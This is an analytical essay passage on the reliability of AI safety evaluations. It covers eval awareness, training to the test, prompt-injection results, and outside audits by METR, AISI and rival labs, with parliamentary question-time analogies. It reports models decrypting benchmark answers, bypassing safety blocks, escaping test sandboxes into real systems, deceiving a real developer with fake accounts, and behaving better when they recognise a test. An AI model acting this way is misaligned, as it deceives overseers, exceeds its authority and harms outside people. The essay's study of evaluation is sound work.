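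A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) discusses a benchmark that asks models to find obscure information online. Its answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, where a model can come across them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers, which takes considerable skill, but a different skill from the one the benchmark measures.

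### Training on the tested situations

Developers also prepare models deliberately. A company worried that its model will delete files without permission may build exercises that tempt it to, penalise the deletions, and then test it on similar exercises. Although this resembles teaching to the test, the preparation has succeeded and a good result is accurate if the safety training carries over to new situations. A learner driver who practises emergency stops for the driving test, for example, can afterwards stop for a child on any street.

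The degree of carry-over can be written as a ratio:

carry-over = improvement in new situations ÷ improvement in tested situations

Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in both tested and new situations before training, and 2% of the time in tested situations afterwards. The table shows three possible results in new situations after training.

| Misbehaviour in new situations after training | Carry-over | Error from relying on the tested 2% |
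|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 1 point |
| 11% | 50% | 9 points |
| 18% | 11% | 16 points |

In the first case, the model has become safer in general. In the last, nearly all of the improvement appears only under test. In the middle case, the training has made the model safer but the test less accurate. Misbehaviour in new situations has fallen by almost half, which is a worthwhile improvement, but anyone who relies on the test will underestimate that misbehaviour more than fivefold. The developer deceives people only if it knows the test gives an underestimate and still presents the 2% as the general rate.

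OpenAI built two of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests after training had finished, so it could not have trained the model on them. In one, a second model has just blocked an action as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In the other, the model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also built no training exercises around the forbidden route in its hacking test, although it had penalised cheating on other tasks.

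These results suggest that Astra's training carried over to some extent, but they don't give a figure for the ratio. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, from the mix of early training data to the grading in later stages, so the improvement can't be credited to any one kind of safety training. The company's staff also wrote the new tests, and may have thought of situations close to the ones they had trained the model for.

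OpenAI's results on prompt injection allow a rougher but more direct comparison. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to divert an AI agent from its task. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them internally. On the hidden-instruction test, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. On 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside security company, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three. Astra therefore improved much less against attacks from another source. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two tests count failures differently and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

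A 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, came closer to isolating the effect of training. The researchers trained existing models not to take covert actions, then tested them in situations unlike those used in training. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The rate at which o3 showed awareness of the test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, so it may have behaved well because it recognised more of the tests.

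If both pairs of figures come from the same runs, stated awareness could account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points, and only if every one of the 4.5% would otherwise have included a covert action. The rest would have to come from better behaviour in general or from recognition that the model did not state. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the researchers had filtered out training examples that showed awareness of a test, and that awareness rose anyway.

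### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators measured exhaust emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a set pattern of speeds. The company's software recognised this pattern and ran the full pollution controls, but on the road it ran them at a much lower level. The regulators set the test, so Volkswagen did not get its good results by choosing a favourable one.

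In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit except on a hilly rural route, which made it hard to argue that the road measurements were too demanding. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that recognised emissions tests, and it later said that about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

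The Volkswagen case differs from AI testing in three ways. People at Volkswagen designed the software to cheat, whereas a language model's tendency to behave differently under test can emerge from training without the developer's knowledge, so finding one doesn't prove dishonesty. Volkswagen's engineers also knew what the software would do when it recognised a test, but a language model that recognises one may behave exactly as it otherwise would, or worse. Finally, the university's researchers could measure the same gas in the laboratory and on the road, while a test of an AI agent seldom has an exact counterpart in ordinary use.

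### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues first measured it systematically in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. The best AUC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work.

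Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. The AUC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's other models.

Measuring awareness also involved selection effects. Needham's team had picked its questions for their performance on one model, and Li and colleagues found that a fixed set could understate another model's AUC by up to 0.08. Ratings of the real-use transcripts also depended on which model had written them. Every judge model rated those written by one Claude model the least test-like, and differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings.

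A model that can classify a transcript when asked may rarely consider the question otherwise, so researchers also look for awareness that arises unprompted. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus speculated in the middle of a task that an odd sentence was there as a joke or to check its attention. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it thought they were testing it, and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening".

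Models do not always write down such suspicions. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant awareness of being tested that did not always appear in the model's reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Counting only written suspicions may therefore underestimate how often models recognise a test.

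The table gives some of the 2026 figures. cheema collected the Claude results from Anthropic's latest audit, and OpenAI reported the others in its card for Astra.

| Model | Test | Sign of awareness | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | Internal signals linked to a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Same | Same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | Same | 36% |
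| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same | Same | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | Stated in reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same, at the same effort | Same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same, at maximum effort | Same | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replay of OpenAI employees' Codex tasks | Same | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same | Same | 9.6% |

Within each test, the newer model shows more awareness. The rates are much lower in the replay of real work, which suggests that models are less suspicious of realistic tasks, though the tests also differ in other ways. Models also wrongly suspected a test 0.76% of the time in the original Codex conversations, which were real work.

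Developers have already lost some of their evidence because models often recognise tests. Anthropic had tested earlier models in staged scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often stated that the scenarios were tests. That is a good reason to distrust the results, but withholding them prevents readers from judging for themselves. Apollo allowed OpenAI to publish its findings on Astra, but warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

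### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The effect of awareness on a test result depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour then changes:

measured rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Here *a* is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *r* is its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *u* is its rate in the others. Suppose *u* is 2% and *r* is zero. If the model recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 1%, which is too low by a factor of two. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.1%, too low by a factor of 20.

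Recognition therefore hides most of a fault only if the system recognises nearly every test, assuming the recognised tests are otherwise like the rest. That assumption may be wrong. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that clear cases of stated awareness appeared mainly in areas such as the most extreme scenarios, which are also where testers look for the worst behaviour.

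If *r* and *u* are equal in comparable situations, the model's behaviour is general in the relevant sense, however often it recognises a test. cheema calls this "evaluation invariance" and complains that Anthropic reports the 43% for Mythos 5.2 but gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Researchers can estimate the difference by suppressing the recognition. They find the pattern of activations that accompanies it, weaken that pattern and run the test again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. After they adjusted its activations, the model behaved during the test as it did with real users. The method can therefore work when researchers already know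 what it should reveal.

Results on commercial models have been mixed. Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested increased its misaligned behaviour, so some of its good conduct had depended on that recognition. A similar adjustment to a later Claude model made it mention testing less often but had little effect on its behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that awareness of testing had risen significantly in Claude Sonnet 5, but that the company had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects". Unchanged behaviour is hard to interpret because the adjustment may have left some of the recognition intact.

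Testers can also do the opposite and tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the task began with a line stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds up, findings about one model's awareness may not apply to its successor.

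A third approach is to make the test more realistic. Rewriting scenarios helps only a little, according to Longterm Wiki. In one researcher's work, models estimated a 90% to 98% probability that a scenario was a test before rewriting, and 80% to 90% afterwards. OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks started from real conversations instead. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

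In that replay, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all the tasks. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. It should have shrunk if Astra had looked safer only because it said more often that it was being tested. This check can't rule out that a model recognised a test without writing that down.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Surprisingly, all six models made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas Volkswagen's cars performed better in emissions tests than on the road.

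Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often misidentified the purpose of the test. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work. To check whether such beliefs affected behaviour, the researchers varied what they told the models about the task. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it.

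This may help to explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned agents' behaviour and so also hinted at the purpose of the test. It also means that a simple correction for awareness is risky. A reader who assumed that models always behave better under test, and so marked down all six of these results, would have made each one less accurate.

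## What outside evaluators have found with their own questions

Outside evaluators can ask a model questions that its developer would not have chosen. If the results are worse than the developer's own, the developer's choice of questions may be the reason. But outside evaluators usually change several things at once. They may also read documents that the public can't, mark the answers more strictly or spend longer looking for problems. Only a difference caused by the questions resembles the gap between a minister's answers to planted questions and to the opposition's.

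Suppose a developer reports that its model misbehaves in 2% of cases, and an outsider reports 10%. To find out how much of the gap came from the questions, someone would have to mark both sets of answers by both standards:

| | Marked by the developer's standard | Marked by the outsider's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's questions | 2% | 4% |
| Outsider's questions | 5% | 10% |

In this invented example, the new questions account for 3 of the 8 points under the developer's standard and 6 under the outsider's. Without all four figures, a reader has to judge the cause from how each side ran its tests.

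Outsiders also depend on developers for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers share private information, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in better access. However, the terms METR has published support their findings.

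### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the API that any software company could use. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards on their own models so that the tests could run. Each chose its own questions and published its findings about the other's models.

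Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company's models appeared to be seriously misaligned, but that they had different weaknesses. In the table, "scheming" covers deceptive or underhand behaviour in pursuit of a goal, and "sycophancy" means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong.

| Subject | Who wrote the test | Better results | Worse results |
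|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying the operator when a user's instructions conflict | OpenAI | Both Claude models, slightly ahead of o3 | The other OpenAI models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | Both Claude models |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 with reasoning on, and o4-mini |
| Refusing to help with misuse | Anthropic | o3 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Anthropic | o3 | All the others, to some degree |

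On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Which behavior is safer depends on what the user would do without an answer.

News reports differ on how o4-mini performed. Techzine groups it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as more likely to help with misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* groups it with o3 as broadly in line with Anthropic's own models. Both could be right if Techzine is describing the misuse tests and Engadget the overall result.

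Anthropic's questions added to the public record. OpenAI had published no evaluations of sycophancy until it launched GPT-5 that August, so anyone relying on its published tests would have learned nothing about the problem in its older models. OpenAI says the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, so they may not have surprised its staff, but the findings still helped readers, who can't see what a company knows but doesn't publish.

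An outside evaluator's questions aren't always harder than the developer's own. To test how Claude models handled conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused conversations its staff had chosen because they defeated particular OpenAI models. The conversations were new to Claude, but because they targeted the faults of OpenAI's models, OpenAI expected the Claude models to do well, and they did. Grading also affected the results. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models were about level with o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

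Anthropic's tests in the exercise also supported OpenAI's earlier finding that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to behave better than its ordinary chat models. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks. A competitor has little reason to pick questions that favor OpenAI's models, so this is better evidence than OpenAI could have produced by repeating its own tests. It applies to how the models rank, not to how often they misbehave in ordinary use, because both companies used deliberately difficult situations. Reasoning did not always help, since Opus 4 schemed more with it switched on.

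### A government test that reached a real person

Britain's AI Security Institute chooses its own tests. In one of its hacking evaluations in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counts this among three major incidents in which AI agents escaped a restricted environment and did things nobody had authorised.

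AISI published its own report of the incident, but its findings on GPT-6 Astra's attacks on simulated suppliers appeared in OpenAI's system card, and OpenAI decided how much of them to include.

AISI was testing Mythos 5's ability to hack when the model deceived a stranger. The model did so because the task gave it a reason to deceive someone and it could evidently reach people outside the test. The finding therefore depended more on the test conditions than on a clever choice of question. It shows that the model can behave this way, but not how often it would.

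AISI, the outside evaluator, found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, and Anthropic, the developer, found the same. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. More tests of the same kind won't settle this if the newer models recognise those tests too.

### What METR found in Anthropic's private reports

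In its autumn 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR relied much less on asking a model new questions. Its staff mostly read Anthropic's own evidence, including parts the public never saw.

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. It had rated the risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less widespread misalignment.

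Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, so the company's claim about alignment had not passed what Mayo calls a severe test.

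A low risk rating that depends on limited capabilities will not last if the models keep improving. Even if Anthropic keeps its safeguards unchanged, the risk could rise with each new model.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This selection effect arose when Anthropic chose what to publish, so an outsider with excellent questions but no access to the internal report might never have discovered it. Readers have to take METR's word for what the examples contained.

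Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, but its conclusions stayed the same. Anthropic had already acknowledged some of the same uncertainty in its own report. It warned, among other things, that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that some forms of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. METR and Anthropic agree on the rating and on several reasons for doubt, but METR thinks those doubts matter more.

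METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

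The private version of the August report was also less reassuring than the public one. Publicly, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Like a good answer to a Dixer, the public statement was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to a doubling.

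In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then prepared an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

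According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that important evidence exists and that an outsider has seen it, which is more than they usually know about an unpublished test. But they can't tell whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

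Results also depend on the choice of method. By METR's main estimate, Anthropic's scores on a capability index had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Two honest evaluators with the same access could therefore have published quite different main findings. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny explains that METR offers two readings of the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second reading is right, benchmark scores make Anthropic's models look weaker relative to their rivals than they are.

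### An incident found while preparing for an evaluator

Sometimes an outsider's presence is enough to reveal a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

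Anthropic found those incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have got online. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed another set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident they found in that set, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

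The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which identified only the same four incidents as serious. This result is reassuring, although it relies on one of Anthropic's models to judge the conduct of others.

Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident when they searched again to prepare for an outside reader, not because of a question from METR. Their first search was too narrow. It covered only transcripts that Anthropic thought were relevant, and the ones it missed contained another break-in. A selection effect like this can arise without anyone trying to make the company look good.

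The explanation for the incidents remained unsettled after they were found. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a complaint that Anthropic told Congress they were best explained by the configuration error, not misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

### A weaker kind of confirmation

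Outsiders can also agree with a developer without adding much evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. METR used ordinary remote access and a little extra information from Anthropic. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task.

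METR concluded that the results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and Anthropic's additional evidence suggested the same. METR also judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

The questions were METR's own, so Anthropic could not have chosen them to flatter the model. But they were too easy to set the upper limit that METR wanted. A model well above the trend might also have solved many of them, so the agreement with the trend is weak evidence that this model isn't well above it. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. The tasks measured capability, so the results also can't confirm that the model is well behaved.

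Anthropic's agreement with OpenAI about reasoning models is more useful, because a different ranking was a real possibility.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need people inside a company who can explain its systems and tell them which records to request. Contact between evaluators and staff came into dispute in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

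The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which the early reports did not name. OpenAI said its investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not disclose what the information was.

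*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts of the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

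Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

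OpenAI rejects that account. It called the matter a "breach of trust", said the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The public statements don't settle who is right. The researchers could have broken a rule about confidential material while sincerely trying to help an evaluator, and only Korbak has linked his dismissal to METR. In OpenAI's favor, it invited METR to investigate one of its most embarrassing failures. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its staff now have reason to be more careful when they talk to evaluators. That care will protect some real secrets, but it may also keep an evaluator from learning which question to ask.

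## Ways of choosing questions and what each corrects

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and not in another. METR took no payment for its study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research and did its own analysis, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Either the side being questioned or someone else can control each of at least seven aspects of a test.

| Part of independence | Who controls it for a Dorothy Dixer | Who controls it for a developer's own test | Remedies aimed at it |
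|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the topic | Minister's office | Developer | Outside questions, random draws |
| Writing the question | Minister's office | Developer's staff, or AI models they instruct | Outside questions, public questions |
| Setting the conditions | The House, through its standing orders | Developer | Tests registered in advance |
| Seeing the question beforehand | Minister | Developer | Held-out questions |
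| Following up | Usually nobody | Developer | Supplementary questions, adaptive testing |
| Deciding what to publish | Parliament, which prints everything | Developer | Tests registered in advance, an evaluator's right to publish |
| Paying | The public | Developer | Pooled or government funding |

Even for a Dixer, the minister controls only three of the seven, while a developer that tests its own model usually controls all seven. Most remedies change one or two, so a reform can do what its supporters promised and still barely change the answers.

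### Relabelling

In February 2015, the lower house of the Australian state of Victoria moved to abolish planted questions, known as Dorothy Dixers. A member of the Parliament of South Australia (2015) told her colleagues that month that Victoria's new Labor government had promised before its election to end the practice, calling it "a total waste of time". SBS's *Vic parliament to scrap Dorothy Dixers* (2015) reported that ministers would also have to answer other members' questions directly, or write a letter if they couldn't.

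Short statements by ministers replaced the planted questions. Under the rules in use eight years later (Parliament of Victoria, 2023), question time lasts until ministers have answered five oral questions and related supplementaries and made up to five statements. Five members from each side may then ask about matters in their own constituencies, and ministers reply in writing within 30 days.

The Victorian Legislative Assembly Standing Orders Committee's *Inquiry into sitting hours and operation of the House* describes this as "the removal of Dorothy Dixer questions" and lists it among the changes to write into the permanent rules. Opposition members disagreed that the practice had ended. Walsh (2015), in *Business of the House*, told the chamber that anyone who believed Dixers had gone was delusional, because each statement was a "2-minute rant" between questions.

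Walsh may well have been right about the content, but a statement isn't presented as a reply to a question, so nobody can count it as an answered one. In McGowan's Australian sample, replacing planted questions with statements would have cut the overall answer rate from 72% to 45%, even with ministers answering the other questions as before.

Clark, in *Labor's question time "reform" turns to farce*, complained that the new rules cut the number of separate questions from ten to five. But if government members had been asking half of the ten, non-government members kept all five of theirs. His complaint about time is stronger, because Labor had promised an hour of questions and he put the real figure at 30 minutes, interrupted by ministers' statements.

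A government in Victoria later tried to bring Dixers back in the upper house, in place of ministers' statements. Patten, an upper house member, opposed the move and said that her constituents had appreciated their absence. Ministers may have wanted to look as if they were being questioned again, and backbenchers may have wanted their chance to speak back. Ministers were no more forthcoming with their opponents after Dixers were relabelled as ministers' statements. In *New measures to clean up Question Time*, Pesutto and Newbury still accused them of refusing to answer or of spending three minutes on another subject.

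A developer can label a demonstration in the same way by stating that it picked ten tasks because its model does them well. The demonstration still shows that the model can do those tasks, and readers who see the label have reason not to infer how often it succeeds at others. But the label has to be prominent. Meta described the version of Llama 4 that it entered on Chatbot Arena as experimental, and the leaderboard's operators still thought Meta should have been clearer.

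### More questions from outside

On 29 October 2025, the Australian Senate voted to make ministers answer five extra questions from non-government senators at every question time. Johnson (2025), in *Labor in revolt over Pocock's move to improve government integrity*, explains that the extra questions were meant to pressure the government into releasing a report on appointments to public boards. The government had held the report since August 2023 and had ignored an order to release it. David Pocock, an independent senator, proposed that the questions continue until it complied, and the Coalition and the Greens supported him.

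The government objected that he was overturning decades of Senate tradition, and threatened to strip opposition members of senior committee posts in the lower house. Smith (2025), one of 19 government senators without a ministerial post, made a better argument in *Statements by Senators*. She said the change denied them the chance to question ministers on behalf of their states. She called them almost a third of the Senate, but 19 of 76 is a quarter. Johnson describes the five questions as additional, which would reduce the government side's share but not its number of questions. Backbenchers have a legitimate interest in raising local problems. A Dixer serves that interest poorly because the minister has chosen the question, and a constituency question of the Victorian kind would serve it better.

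Patrick (2025) writes in *Jobs4mates. Wong restores duopoly control over Senate, appoints mate* that by 11 November question time was back to normal and the government still had not released the report. Patrick, a former senator, suspects that Penny Wong, the government's leader in the Senate, privately warned the Coalition that it would get the same treatment in office.

Extra questions increase the number of answers outsiders get, but not the share of their questions that are answered. At the 45% answer rate McGowan found in the lower house, five more questions a day would produce about two more answers. In AI testing, a second outside evaluator adds little if it asks about the same subjects as the first. Pocock's arrangement also depended on a majority that could change its mind, much as most outside evaluators depend on a developer that can withdraw their access.

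### Questions from the public

Jeremy Corbyn became leader of Britain's Labour Party in September 2015 and began putting questions from members of the public to the prime minister, David Cameron. Bull, a psychologist who studies how politicians avoid questions, counted Cameron's explicit replies over the first 20 sessions. Cameron replied explicitly to 23% of the questions from the public and 20% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. These rates are far below McGowan's figures for Britain, partly because Bull gave no credit for partial answers and looked only at exchanges between the two leaders.

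A leader of the opposition gets six questions a session, so the study covered about 120 questions. Even if Corbyn had split them equally between the two kinds, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points. Bull's result therefore rules out a large improvement but not a modest one.

Corbyn changed who wrote some of the questions, but there was little reason to expect a transformation because he still decided which to read out and nobody could make Cameron reply. Similarly, volunteers wrote every prompt on Chatbot Arena, but some developers could still choose which of their scores to publish.

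The comparison with Cameron is imperfect because he understood the questions and had political reasons to avoid them, whoever wrote them. A language model usually tries to answer, so a new author who asks about something the developer neglected can learn a good deal, as Anthropic did when it tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy.

### Random draws

Since 1989, a random ballot has decided the order of the questions that British MPs submit for oral answer. Tucker (2013) explains in *Parliamentary Questions and the Probability of Reelection* that officials draw as many questions as ministers could conceivably reach in the time, up to 25, and discard the rest. Each MP whose turn comes may ask one follow-up, and ministers answer in writing any listed question they don't reach.

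Tucker wanted to use the ballot as a natural experiment on whether asking questions helps members keep their seats, so he looked for ways the selection might not be random. He found that an absent member's question gets no oral answer, that ministers take duplicate questions together, and that a slow session gets through fewer questions. A minister who talks at length can't change the order of the list, but can keep the questions at the bottom from being asked aloud.

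The ballot also draws only from the questions that members submit. Government members, who asked roughly half of the British questions in McGowan's sample, can submit friendly ones. The ballot therefore limits the whips' control over who asks but doesn't prevent anyone from planting a question.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is a random sample of real requests to its model. OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks was a step toward this. But a plain random sample contains few of the situations where failure matters most.

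Imagine that 2% of a coding agent's tasks involve live passwords. The agent misuses the passwords in 10% of those tasks, and something goes wrong in 0.1% of the rest. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would include about 20 with passwords. Two failures among those 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If the testers instead drew 500 tasks at random from each group, they would expect about 50 failures in the password group and could narrow the range to about 8% to 13%. They could then recover the overall rate by weighting each group by its share of real use:

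overall rate = 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

Deliberately choosing more of the difficult cases need not bias the results here, because the testers know how common each group is and draw at random within it. But only the developer has the usage records, so readers have to trust it about which tasks it included unless an outsider draws the sample or at least checks the draw. Users' privacy also limits how many outsiders can read their conversations.

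### Follow-up questions

An evasive reply often works because it looks like an answer. Bull studied evasive replies by Prime Minister Theresa May, who ignored the question in 43% of them and modified it in 26%. A follow-up lets the questioner point out that the original question wasn't answered.

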